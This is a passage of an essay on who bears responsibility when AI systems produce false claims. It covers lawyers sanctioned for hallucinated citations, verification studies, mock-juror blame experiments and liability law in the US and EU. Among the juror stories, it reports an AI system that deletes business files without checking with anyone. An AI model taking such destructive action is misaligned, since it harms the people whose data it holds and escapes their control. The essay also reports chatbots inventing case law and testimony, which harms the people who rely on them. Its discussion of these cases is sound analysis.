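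What lawyers do after someone finds the mistake also affects the penalty. In a Pennsylvania case from January 2026, two lawyers had submitted at least eight invented citations. Judge Mark Kearney ordered one to pay $4,000 to a legal charity and the other to share his firm's new AI policy with a lawyers' association, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026). The penalties differed because one lawyer blamed the schedule and fired a law clerk, while the other promptly admitted the error and took a course on using AI, according to eDiscovery Today's *Case Citation Hallucinations Lead to Different Sanctions for Each Lawyer* (2026).

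A correction must also withdraw the claim that the false source supported. In the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over a winery, the plaintiffs' briefs contained 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations. Their lawyers deleted the fake cases but left the statements of law that relied on them, which the court called a cover-up, according to Vaquill. In Brandom's terms, the lawyers remained committed to those statements after losing their entitlement to them. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) adds that one of the clients may have helped produce the fakes. That did not excuse the lawyers, who had taken no steps to verify the citations. The penalties eventually exceeded $110,000, the highest figure for any American lawyer's case in the database.

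Courts sometimes decline to divide liability among the people responsible. In 2026 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit made two lawyers *jointly and severally liable* for their opponents' legal fees of $26,315.09, as Dinsmore reported in *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals*. The opponents could therefore collect the full amount from either lawyer, so the risk that one lawyer could not pay fell on the other rather than on the opponents.

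A law firm can sometimes avoid responsibility where Air Canada could not. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. One of its lawyers, who chaired its AI committee, filed invented quotations. His correction removed the quotation marks but left the false account of the cases in place. The court spared the firm and ordered him to pay $2,500 himself. This seems fair, since he knew the rules better than most and had been told about the error. But if a policy were always enough to protect a firm, firms would have an incentive to write strict policies and leave employees too little time to follow them.

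### Doctors and AI advice

Medical regulators take a similar view. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised in 2024 that doctors who use AI remain responsible for their decisions and for any resulting harm. If a patient sues, courts usually ask whether the doctor acted as a reasonably competent doctor would have. The same test applies when the doctor used AI, though AI may change what a competent doctor would do.

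Checking a program's output is much harder for doctors than for lawyers. A lawyer can find out in a minute whether *Hockett v. City of Topeka* exists, but a radiologist cannot look up whether the shadow that a program has marked on a scan is a tumour. She has to form her own opinion, and the program may respond to features of the image that she cannot see. American law partly reflects this problem. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises doctors is exempt from regulation as a medical device, but only if it is meant to let them independently review the basis for its recommendations.

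Doctors can also get into trouble for ignoring AI advice. A lawyer wouldn't be punished for leaving out a case that ChatGPT suggested, but a doctor who overrules a correct warning about cancer may have to explain why. In a 2021 experiment, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked mock jurors to judge doctors who had received AI advice. When the advice was to give standard treatment, the jurors judged doctors who accepted it more favourably than doctors who rejected it. A doctor who expects such judgements has a reason to follow the advice even when she doubts it, which weakens the check she is there to provide.

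### When is it fair to expect users to check?

A duty to check is fair only if the user can carry it out, which takes time, skill and access to the grounds for the claim. Most lawyers have all three. They can read a judgment, look up published decisions and ask for an extension if a deadline is too tight, though Lexos's lawyers never asked. They still need to check when they use a specialist product. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues found that legal research tools that look up sources before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

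The case against people who represent themselves is weaker. Many of them turn to a chatbot because they cannot afford a lawyer, and they may not know where to find a decision or how to tell whether it is relevant. In Canada, 81% of the rulings Zheng had counted by June 2026 involved people without a lawyer. He thinks courts expect more of lawyers, who have a professional duty not to mislead the court. That distinction makes sense, although an invented case wastes the other side's money whoever cites it.

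Sometimes the person who suffers is the lawyer's client. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a lawyer who relied on police testimony that ChatGPT had invented. The court fined the lawyer, but the appeal belonged to a client convicted of murder, who was in no position to check the filing.

Ordinary users often lack access to the grounds for a model's claims. Michael Jülich argues in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) that when a machine gives a verdict without grounds that people can identify and challenge, the burden of justification shifts onto them, and they have to reconstruct the reasons for a claim that somebody else's system presented as settled. Jülich cites P. D. Magnus, who points out that the usual ways of judging a source do not work well for chatbots. A reader can ask who wrote an article and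 whether the author has been right before, but a chatbot's answer has no such author.

The pharmacy's customer was better placed than Jülich's citizen to check the answer, because she needed no training to read the packet. But she had no reason to look, since the answer came from a pharmacy and sounded certain.

### Do people check?

Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, tested what makes people want to verify an AI answer. They showed 1,417 participants in Germany answers to political questions about the 2024 European elections. They independently varied four features of the answers: whether a disclaimer advised checking, which sources were cited (if any), accuracy, and topic. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

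Neither the disclaimer nor the cited sources made participants significantly more likely to choose to verify the answer, and highly credible sources made them less likely to do so. Participants were more likely to check when they already doubted the answer. Whether the topic mattered to them personally had no consistent effect.

The result about credible sources is not necessarily a sign of carelessness, since it is sensible to think an answer more likely to be true if it cites a reliable newspaper. But a citation shows only that the answer names a source, and somebody has to open the source to find out whether it supports the claim. Google's overview of the Munich publishers cited a law firm's warning that was about another company.

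The study measured choices in an experiment, where a wrong answer had no consequences for participants. A patient about to swallow the tablets might be more careful. But other research also suggests that trust reduces checking. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a large experiment in which people who trusted the search results more spent less time evaluating them.

Checking does not always help, either. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) describes a study in which 22 people answered questions using web search and a chatbot. The researchers judged some answers against the consensus of the Cochrane Institute, which reviews medical evidence. They found no evidence that participants who checked more were more often right, particularly on the harder tasks. The one time a participant asked the chatbot for studies that supported its claim, it worked. A sample of 22 is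 too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and people may have checked more when they found a question difficult. Still, the finding suggests that spending time on checking is not enough if users can't tell good evidence from bad.

Users can still be at fault for carelessness, even when it is common. But the evidence matters more for companies. If a pharmacy chain can predict that most customers will not check a confident answer, it cannot count their checking as one of its safeguards.

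### The moral crumple zone

Companies and institutions sometimes put a person in charge of a system that she cannot really control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

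One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made mistakes, but years of automated flying had given them little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over when the aircraft was hardest to fly.

The sanctioned lawyers mostly do not fit this description. Seth chose the tool and could have looked up the cases. Joe could have read the brief, and even Cooper, who had only a few hours, could have refused to sign. The junior pharmacist who has to answer for chatbot replies she never sees is a better example. A doctor could be in the same position if a hospital gave her an AI system, cut her appointments to a few minutes each because the system was supposed to save time, and still required her to confirm every recommendation.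 She could then be blamed for errors even though her approval would not be much of a check.

### What mock jurors do with a machine's share of the blame

In November 2026, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues published *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, an experiment on where blame goes when people want to blame an AI system and the law does not let them. They recruited 199 American adults online to act as mock jurors. Each of them first learned a simplified legal test of fault, under which an action counts only if it showed a lack of care, if the harm would probably not have happened without it, and if that kind of harm was foreseeable. They then judged two of four stories:

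- *Fake kidnapping.* Somebody used AI to clone a voice from a woman's TikTok videos, and her husband fell for the scam without verifying it.
- *Weight-loss plan.* A man with kidney problems followed a diet that a friend had obtained from an AI system, and ignored its advice to see a doctor.
- *Leaked manuscript.* An editor gave an author's unpublished text to an AI system, which later disclosed it.
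- *Data loss.* An AI system deleted business files from a server whose manager had ignored two emails about making backups.

In the first phase, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. In the second, the researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In the third, participants learned legal rules about compensation and divided the fault once more, while an on-screen calculator converted their percentages into dollars.

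In the first phase, 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one of their stories. They did so in about a quarter of all their judgements, mostly in the stories about the manuscript and the files, where the deployer had helped cause the harm. One participant gave 65% of the blame to the AI that deleted the files "without checking with anyone first" and saw no reason to blame its maker separately. Another gave the AI some of the blame but added that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

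Nguyen and colleagues use the term *blame leakage* for a shift of some of the AI's share to the victim or the user in the second phase. They measure it in two ways, and three participants' judgements about the leaked manuscript illustrate both. All three started with the same percentages.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, all three participants | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
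| Second phase, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second phase, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second phase, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A moved the AI's whole share to the deployer, so nothing leaked. On the *absolute* measure, any other increase counts as leakage, apart from very small ones. By that standard B leaked 8 points, 2 to the victim and 6 to the user. But B only scaled everybody up so that the total would again be 100. The *proportional* measure allows for this by comparing each new percentage with

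(old percentage) × 100 / (100 − the AI's percentage).

For the victim, this is 10 × 100 / 85, or about 11.8%, so B shows no proportional leakage. Participant C shows leakage on both measures. After learning that the AI could not bear fault, C blamed the deployer less than before and blamed the victim more than twice as much.

Among the judgements that had blamed the AI, blame leaked in 73% on the absolute measure and 27% on the proportional one. On the absolute measure, it went only to the user in 31 of the 97 judgements, only to the victim in 23, and to both in 17.

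The gap between 73% and 27% reflects a disagreement about who should take on the AI system's share of the blame. If the system resembles an employee, the company should take the whole share, as an employer would, and 73% is the right figure. If it resembles a bankrupt defendant, American courts would usually divide its share among the others in proportion to their fault, and 27% is the right figure. The lower figure is also safer evidence of a psychological effect, because the percentages had to add up to 100, so someone's share had to rise.

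Even 27% may be partly noise, because every participant received the news about legal personhood and no comparison group answered the same question twice without it. Some participants may have changed their minds for other reasons, such as having thought about the story for longer. Participant C's answer could be an example, since the AI's legal status doesn't make the author of a leaked manuscript more careless.

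In all four stories, the victim and the user were different people. The pharmacy's customer is both, because she typed the question and swallowed the tablets. If people assign some blame to users and some to victims, they could blame her for both roles, but nobody has yet tested such a case.

### Do jurors bend the facts to fit the law?

Small shifts in blame can matter a great deal because some legal rules have thresholds. Suppose a victim has lost $100,000 and a jury finds her 1% at fault. She would receive $99,000 in most American states, but nothing in the few that follow *contributory negligence*. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether jurors who learn about such a threshold adjust their findings to help the victim. In the third phase, two-thirds of the participants learned one of four threshold rules, and the rest learned only rules without thresholds.

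| Rule | Effect of the threshold | Estimated increase in findings that favour the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | A deployer with any fault may have to pay the user's share as well | 0.6 points |
| Contributory negligence | A victim with any fault gets nothing | 2.2 points |
| Modified comparative negligence | A victim with 50% of the fault or more gets nothing | 4.7 points |
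| Modified joint and several liability | A deployer with at least 51% of the fault may have to pay the user's share as well | 6.8 points |

No single rule had a statistically significant effect, but together the rules raised findings on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 points, with a margin from 0.3 to 7.6. Participants who knew about a threshold crossed it in 10 of 258 judgements, and those who did not know about it crossed it in 3 of 131.

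The few who crossed the threshold rarely admitted why. One lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to save his compensation, and repeated the same explanation as before. Another raised the deployer's fault from 10% to 51%, assuming that the deployer had told the user the manuscript would be safe, though this was not in the story. These answers look like attempts to reach a particular result, but it is hard to be sure with so few of them.

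The researchers conclude that thresholds rarely change what jurors find, and use this to support a reform of liability rules. But their data are also compatible with larger effects. The margin of error for the 51% threshold rule runs up to almost 15 points. Many participants had also assigned a share of fault far from the threshold before they learned about it, so they would have had to change their answers a lot to cross it.

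Real juries may behave differently for other reasons too. The mock jurors all had at least a bachelor's degree, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey did not finish it. The mock jurors read a paragraph about each case, heard no witnesses or lawyers, and did not deliberate with one another. Deliberation might correct an odd answer like participant C's, or spread it. The stories also treated the deployer as a single company, which leaves out disputes between a pharmacy chain and its AI supplier.

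### Blame, mind and money

The mock jurors who saw AI as more like a person blamed the AI in the stories only slightly more. They rated how far the AI systems they used every day could plan and control themselves, and how far those systems could feel pain or pleasure. These ratings had correlations of 0.12 and 0.11 with blame. So many people seem willing to assign fault to a machine without believing that it has anything to lose, a condition that Butlin and Viebahn think a sanction requires. However, the ratings concerned different systems from those in the stories, and the questions about planning were not very reliable.

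Nguyen and colleagues review earlier experiments, which gave conflicting results on how much people blame machines. Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer found in 2021 that participants blamed a human, a group and a robot to a similar degree. Edmond Awad and colleagues found in 2020 that when a human driver and an automated one both made mistakes in the same car, people blamed the automated one less. In 2021, Matija Franklin and colleagues compared human and automated drivers in a range of difficult situations and found that people blamed the automated ones more. The results evidently depend a lot on the wording and the comparison.

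Blaming a machine also differs from deciding who should pay. When Gabriel Lima and colleagues asked people in 2023 about harm that machines had caused, respondents held both developers and users responsible but expected developers to pay more. This is better news for victims than the leakage results, though compatible with them. A juror can think that a user behaved badly and still want the richer company to pay, but she can't record that preference on a form that covers only percentages of fault.

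When people are not judging a particular accident, they tend to hold chatbots responsible for very little. In *Who's Sorry Now*, a study of which apologies people prefer from chatbots, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 participants how far chatbots control and are responsible for their actions and the consequences. The average answer was 2.53 on a scale from 1 to 7. About 39% of the participants' explanations said that a chatbot is only code that does what somebody programmed it to do, and 30% said that it is a machine without consciousness or feelings.

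Those answers conflict less with the mock jurors' than they seem to, since almost two-thirds of the jurors never blamed the AI, and the question about chatbots mixed responsibility with control. Another 31% of the explanations pointed to the people behind the chatbot. One participant thought its creators must make it worth using and its users must not misuse it. This view doesn't settle how to divide the blame when a user doesn't misuse the chatbot but believes a wrong answer.

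## Which liability rules could assign responsibility for machine-generated claims?

After jurors divide the blame for a harmful answer, the liability rule determines how much the victim receives. Suppose the pharmacy's customer tells her father that adults can take twelve paracetamol tablets a day, and he takes them and ends up in hospital. His medical bills and lost wages come to $100,000. He could try to recover the money from his daughter as the user, from the pharmacy chain, or from the AI company that developed the model.

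### Four routes to compensation

| Rule | Who pays | What the father must prove | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Anyone who was careless | A lack of care that caused his loss | Taking the precautions a court would expect, and keeping records of them |
| Strict product liability | The maker of a defective product | A defect that injured him, but not carelessness | Reducing errors, or insuring against them and charging more |
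| Employer-style liability | The deployer, for the system's acts as well as its own | That an employee who gave the same answer would have been careless | Choosing and supervising a chatbot as carefully as staff |
| Joint and several liability | Any liable defendant, for up to the whole sum | Whatever made the defendants liable in the first place | Checking business partners and making sure they can pay |

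Negligence is the most familiar of these rules, but the father would struggle to prove it because the two companies hold the evidence about testing. If they can show that they took the usual precautions, as OpenAI did when Mark Walters sued it, they may owe the father nothing for a false answer.

Strict product liability makes a manufacturer liable for injuries caused by a defective product, however careful it was. In 1944 Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court defended the rule, arguing that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost over everyone who buys the product. Nguyen and colleagues, who ran the mock-juror study, think most AI companies can do the same, but no American state has enacted strict liability for AI products.

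The difficulty is deciding what counts as a defect. A car is defective if its brakes fail, but every language model sometimes gives a false answer. If one false answer were enough, the developer would be insuring the public against every mistake the model makes. If only an unusually high error rate counted, the father would need statistics from thousands of conversations he has never seen.

Employer-style liability avoids much of this, because courts already know what a careful pharmacist would say about paracetamol. The chain would have to pay even if it had tested the chatbot thoroughly. Nguyen and colleagues add that a company could not escape liability by replacing staff with AI, which might slow layoffs. The comparison with an employee is imperfect because the chain cannot retrain a model it rents, but it can restrict what the chatbot answers or change supplier.

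### The same loss under different rules

Suppose a jury wants to assign 16% of the fault to the AI company, 32% to the chain, 24% to the daughter, 8% to the father and 20% to the chatbot. The chatbot is not a legal person, so its 20% has to go to somebody else. If the jury scales up the other shares in proportion, they become 20%, 40%, 30% and 10%. If the chain is liable for the chatbot as it would be for an employee, the chain's share rises to 52% and the others keep their original shares.

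If both companies instead took reasonable care, the jury would assign 40% of the responsibility to the chatbot, 45% to the daughter and 15% to the father. The daughter has no money in either version. The table shows what the father could collect.

| Rule | Both companies careless | Both companies careful |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, each party owes only its own share | $60,000 | $0 |
| Negligence, with unpaid shares redistributed | $85,714 | $0 |
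| Negligence, with joint and several liability | $90,000 | $0 |
| Employer-style liability, each party owes only its own share | $68,000 | $40,000 |
| Employer-style liability, with joint liability from 51% of the fault | $92,000 | $40,000 |
| Strict product liability | $92,000 | $85,000 |
| Negligence, where any fault by the victim bars his claim | $0 | $0 |

When each party owes only its own share, the father loses the $30,000 that his daughter cannot pay. Some American states redistribute an unpaid share among the remaining parties, including a victim who was partly at fault. The father would then lose $30,000 × 10/70, or about $4,286. Under joint and several liability, he can demand the full $90,000 from the chain, which must then try to recover the others' shares.

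Employer-style liability can also push a company over a fault threshold. The chain reaches 51% only if the chatbot's share counts as the chain's own. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar result in the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*. The jury put 45% of the fault on an employer and 19% on its employee. The court added the two shares to get 64%, which crossed the state's 60% threshold and made the employer liable for the other defendant's share as well.

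The product liability row assumes that the court finds the chatbot defective, holds both companies liable for the whole loss, and deducts only the father's own share. If the court found no defect, he would get nothing under this rule.

If the companies were careless, the father's main problem is that his daughter cannot pay, and joint liability solves it. If they were careful, joint liability doesn't help him, because neither company is liable in negligence. Such cases may become more common. As testing improves, a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones that reasonable care did not prevent, and victims who rely on negligence will have to bear the losses from more of them.

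### A narrow exception for generative AI

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability when two or more parties deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care and together caused an indivisible injury. In a state where each party normally owes only its own share, this exception would raise the father's compensation from $60,000 to $90,000. As worded, it seems to leave out a developer that only supplied the model, in which case the AI company would pay its $20,000 and the chain would pay the other $70,000.

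Such an exception has precedents in Nevada and Oregon, which generally make each negligent defendant pay only its own share but preserve joint liability for some kinds of pollution. Nguyen and colleagues also infer from their experiment that real juries would not wrongly find a rich deployer at fault to help a victim.

The proposal does not help when the chatbot's share of the blame falls on the victim himself. It could also be harsh on a company that was only slightly careless. If the chain were 1% at fault and the daughter 89%, the chain could owe the father $90,000. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the burden on small companies but think the stronger incentive to prevent harm justifies it. Requiring a minimum share of fault, as several states already do, would reduce the unfairness. The exception also covers users, so if the chain went bankrupt and the daughter had savings, her father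 could claim the chain's share from her.

### What European law covers

The European Union has gone furthest towards strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The rules apply to products released after that date. The text published by the Council of the EU (2024) extends no-fault liability to software. A later passage, reproduced by the legal site Lexaris, names AI systems and includes software used over the internet.

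Some countries will be late to adopt the directive into national law. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet sent its bill to parliament. Until national law has changed, a directive does not normally let one private party sue another. Januschewsky, who builds his own software, thinks the new liability will matter more than the AI Act to small firms like his. A maker can also be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to provide a security update, as long as it still controls the software.

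The directive covers only some kinds of loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries to people but not for lost money. The directive would therefore not have helped Jake Moffatt, who lost part of an airfare, or Robby Starbuck, who complains of damage to his reputation, but it does cover physical injuries such as the father's liver damage.

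It is less clear whether a false statement is the kind of cause the directive covers. Its preamble, quoted in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, states that information is not a product, so product liability should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. The EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly under the old directive in 2021, when it held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes.

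An AI company could argue that its chatbot's answer is also information, and that it harmed the father in the same way as a misprint in a book, because somebody believed it. His lawyer could reply that the software, not an author, generated the answer while running, and the preamble says that software can cause damage "through its execution." No court has decided the point yet, but the lawyer's argument seems better where the developer sells the chatbot as a source of medical answers, since producing them is then the product's purpose.

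If the father wins that point, the directive also helps him by making companies that are liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable. Courts can order the companies to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect when technical complexity makes it too hard to prove.

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 to deal with carelessness. It would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, discussed the resulting gaps and the case for a new proposal in Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the centrist parties supporting the Commission's president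 disagree about reviving liability rules. Product liability leaves out some losses, such as a ruined reputation, and victims of these losses still depend on each country's own rules.

### The duties in the AI Act

The AI Act sets duties in advance and provides for fines, not compensation. It defines a "provider" as a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A pharmacy chain that brands a chatbot as its own might therefore be a provider as well as a deployer.

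An amending regulation postponed several of the Act's deadlines. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, and from the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
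|---|---|---|
| Document general-purpose models and inform companies that build on them | Developers of those models | Since 2 August 2025 |
| Let people know that they are dealing with an AI system | Providers | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Mark synthetic text, images and sound as machine-generated | Providers | Since 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems released before August |
| Disclose deepfakes | Deployers | Since 2 August 2026 |
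| Test accuracy and allow human oversight in listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | Providers | From 2 December 2027 |
| Follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee those uses | Deployers | From 2 December 2027 |
| Meet the high-risk rules for AI built into regulated products | Providers and deployers | From 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay is that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards on high-risk systems. By October 2026 they had published one of those standards.

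Most of these duties would not have changed the chatbot's answer. The Act requires that the pharmacy's customer be able to tell she is talking to a machine, but it contains no general duty to make the machine's answers true. Its accuracy rules apply only to high-risk systems, and an ordinary shopping assistant probably isn't one.

### Colorado's rule of relative fault

Colorado has passed a law that divides fault between AI developers and deployers. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026 to replace an earlier law on high-risk AI, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The federal Justice Department had joined the challenge to the earlier law, which President Trump had singled out as excessive regulation, according to the law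 firm Holland & Knight (2026).

The new act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), concerns technology that influences important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a home, a loan or health care. If such a decision breaks the state's anti-discrimination laws, the court must divide fault among developers and deployers according to "their relative fault for the violation."

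Suppose a landlord's scoring program rejects a tenant because of her race, she loses $100,000, and the court finds the developer 40% at fault and the landlord 60%. She can collect $40,000 from the developer and $60,000 from the landlord. If the developer is bankrupt, she gets only the landlord's $60,000 unless existing law allows joint liability, because the act does not create joint and several liability. The act also doesn't assign her any share of the fault unless existing law would.

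The developer is liable only if the landlord used the program in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. This gives developers a reason to state clearly what their systems are for, and deployers a reason to keep within those limits. The act also voids most contract terms that would make one company cover liability for the other's acts. Nguyen and colleagues assume that developers and deployers can settle such matters by contract, but a small landlord may have little power to negotiate with a large AI company. Colorado's rule protects the landlord from having to pay the developer's share as a condition of using its software.

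The act doesn't cover most false statements. It excludes chatbots that give consumers information or answer questions, if nobody markets or intends them for important decisions and their terms of use forbid using them that way. The act normally wouldn't cover a general-purpose chatbot that tells a tenant the wrong notice period, but it covers the landlord's scoring program even if every fact the program reports is true. People harmed by the chatbot keep any claims they had under other laws.

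Enforcement may be weak. Only the attorney general can enforce the duties to inform and review, and until 2030 companies generally get 60 days to correct a violation. For the first year, legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 and assumed the work would take less than half of one additional employee's time.

| Law | Harm it covers | False statements by a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
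| EU Product Liability Directive | Mainly injury and damage to property or data | Uncertain when a statement causes an injury; not lost money or reputation |
| EU AI Act | Risks to safety and rights, through advance duties and fines | Only indirectly, through rules on disclosure and on accuracy in high-risk uses |
| Colorado's act | Discriminatory decisions | Only if the statement influences such a decision |

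Neither Europe nor Colorado has created a general remedy for people who believe a false answer, so these people still depend on older law such as misrepresentation and defamation.

### A legal duty to tell the truth

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, propose to address falsehood directly. They worry less about obvious fabrications than about *careless speech*, their term for confident answers with small errors, oversimplifications or a hidden bias towards one view. A person falsely accused of fraud can sue, but an answer that slightly misrepresents research on back pain may injure nobody in particular. Millions of such answers could still gradually make public knowledge worse.

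In "Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?", Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose a legal duty for providers to build truthful models. They found few duties to tell the truth in European law, and most of those apply only to particular professions, sectors or public bodies. They see the most promising precedent in a German ruling that Google could be liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. That ruling is narrower than their proposal because Google had to act only once it knew that a suggestion was unlawful, and removing a falsehood after a complaint is much easier than preventing falsehoods on every subject.

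Wachter and colleagues propose a duty to *minimise* careless speech. Developers would have to use open and democratic processes to align their models with "ground truth" and design them to draw on varied and representative sources. The duty would fall on the companies, so it does not require a model to understand truth. Wachter and colleagues also claim that models have no internal conception of confidence. This is too strong, given the internal states that researchers have since linked to retraction, but the proposal doesn't depend on it.

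The most obvious problem is deciding what is true, which Wachter and colleagues raise themselves. In machine learning, "ground truth" means the reference answers against which developers measure a model, and these answers can be wrong. Removing every error before release would require a complete body of knowledge that everyone accepts, which does not exist.

Where experts agree on the answer to a question, such as the maximum dose of paracetamol, a regulator could require developers to test their models on it and publish the results. Experts disagree about whether a minimum wage reduces employment. A duty to represent several views makes sense for that question, but if it also covered whether vaccines cause autism, models might present rumour as equal to evidence. Somebody would have to decide which questions are open, and that decision is often disputed. A duty to express uncertainty when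 the evidence is weak would be easier to apply, since a regulator could measure how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

A legal duty to be truthful could threaten free expression. A government that can fine a company for untruthful answers about elections can also pressure it to give answers that suit the government. Developers might respond by making their chatbots refuse political or medical questions, which would deprive users of true answers along with false ones. American courts would probably resist a broad duty. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and a majority of the justices agreed that a statement does not lose constitutional protection merely because it is false.

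Wachter and colleagues can answer part of this objection. A duty to test a model and correct known errors regulates how a company works, much as professional rules require pharmacists to be competent without dictating their political opinions. This reply is convincing for medicine or law but weaker for a general-purpose chatbot, where the duty would have to cover the subjects on which official judgements of truth are most dangerous. Ordinary lawsuits give the state less power, because a court decides only whether one statement was false and caused harm. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, urges American courts to hold the companies responsible for such harms. But lawsuits do little about small errors that harm nobody in particular, so they would not fully replace the duty.

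### Could the chatbot be the defendant?

A *legal person* can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", who would be responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and the Commission did not take up the idea. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws against granting legal personhood to AI.

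Corporations show that legal personality does not require a mind. The law could in principle treat a chatbot like a corporation and require it to have a fund or an insurance policy. This might give models one of the institutional positions that Fenoglio thinks they currently lack.

In the worked example, making the chatbot a legal person would protect the companies that built it and put it online. Suppose the chatbot keeps its 20% of the fault and owns nothing. If each party owes only its own share, the father can collect $16,000 from the AI company and $32,000 from the chain. That total of $48,000 is less than he would get under any rule in the earlier table except the one that bars his claim entirely. If both companies were careful, he gets nothing, because only the chatbot and his daughter would be responsible for any share, and the chatbot has no money.

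A compulsory fund would avoid this result. If it paid the chatbot's $20,000, the father would receive $68,000, the same as if the chain were liable for the chatbot as an employer. But the same companies would most likely finance the fund, so it is hard to see what the chatbot's legal personality adds.

Corporations also shield people from liability, since shareholders normally lose only what they invested. The law accepts this partly because a corporation has directors with legal duties, who can respond to a penalty by changing what the company does. Courts can also sometimes hold owners liable when they abuse this protection. A chatbot has no directors, and fining it would not change its answers unless the developer or deployer changed them. There is little reason to sue an AI system instead of its developer or deployer unless it comes to hold money and make decisions that no person or company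 controls.

### What insurers will cover

Strict liability depends on insurance, because Traynor's argument for it holds only if makers can buy cover at a reasonable price. Colorado's legislators barred a developer and a landlord from shifting liability onto each other by contract, but allowed either to insure against it.

According to *Courts to Companies* (2026), from the trade publication PYMNTS, courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses bear the cost of invented answers. Some insurers have done so by narrowing their policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. A pharmacy chain with such a clause in its policy would have to pay the father from its own funds.

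Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched policies through the Lloyd's of London market for claims over errors by chatbots and similar tools. The policies pay only if the system performs worse than the insurer initially expected. This gives a company an incentive to watch for a decline in accuracy, but it leaves the expected errors uncovered. If the pharmacy's chatbot got 5% of doses wrong in tests and the same share in use, the policy might not cover the answer that injured the father.

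## How could machine-generated claims be made open to checking, challenge and correction?

Compensation can pay for treating a damaged liver, but it cannot undo the damage. If the pharmacy's chatbot had been unable to state a dose without showing its source, the customer might not have taken twelve tablets. Some proposals would require checks like this before a claim reaches anyone. Some existing laws let people demand a correction without suing for damages.

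### No verdict without a certificate

Jülich makes the most demanding proposal. He thinks that being right most of the time does not entitle a machine to give a flat yes or no on a serious matter. He takes the idea from L. E. J. Brouwer, a Dutch mathematician who held that nobody may assert a mathematical claim without a construction that proves it. For example, most mathematicians would say that the digit 7 either does or doesn't appear infinitely often in the decimal expansion of pi, even if nobody knows which. Brouwer would not assert even that until somebody had established one side.

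Jülich's rule applies where a system's output can affect public debate or somebody's health, liberty or legal status. There, the system may assert or deny a claim only with a *certificate*, a record of grounds that auditors can check and the public can contest. The system's published rules must state who can ask for a re-examination, what they can challenge, and how a successful challenge changes the answer. Each answer has one of three statuses:

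- *Licensed assertion*: a valid certificate supports the claim, and none supports its denial.
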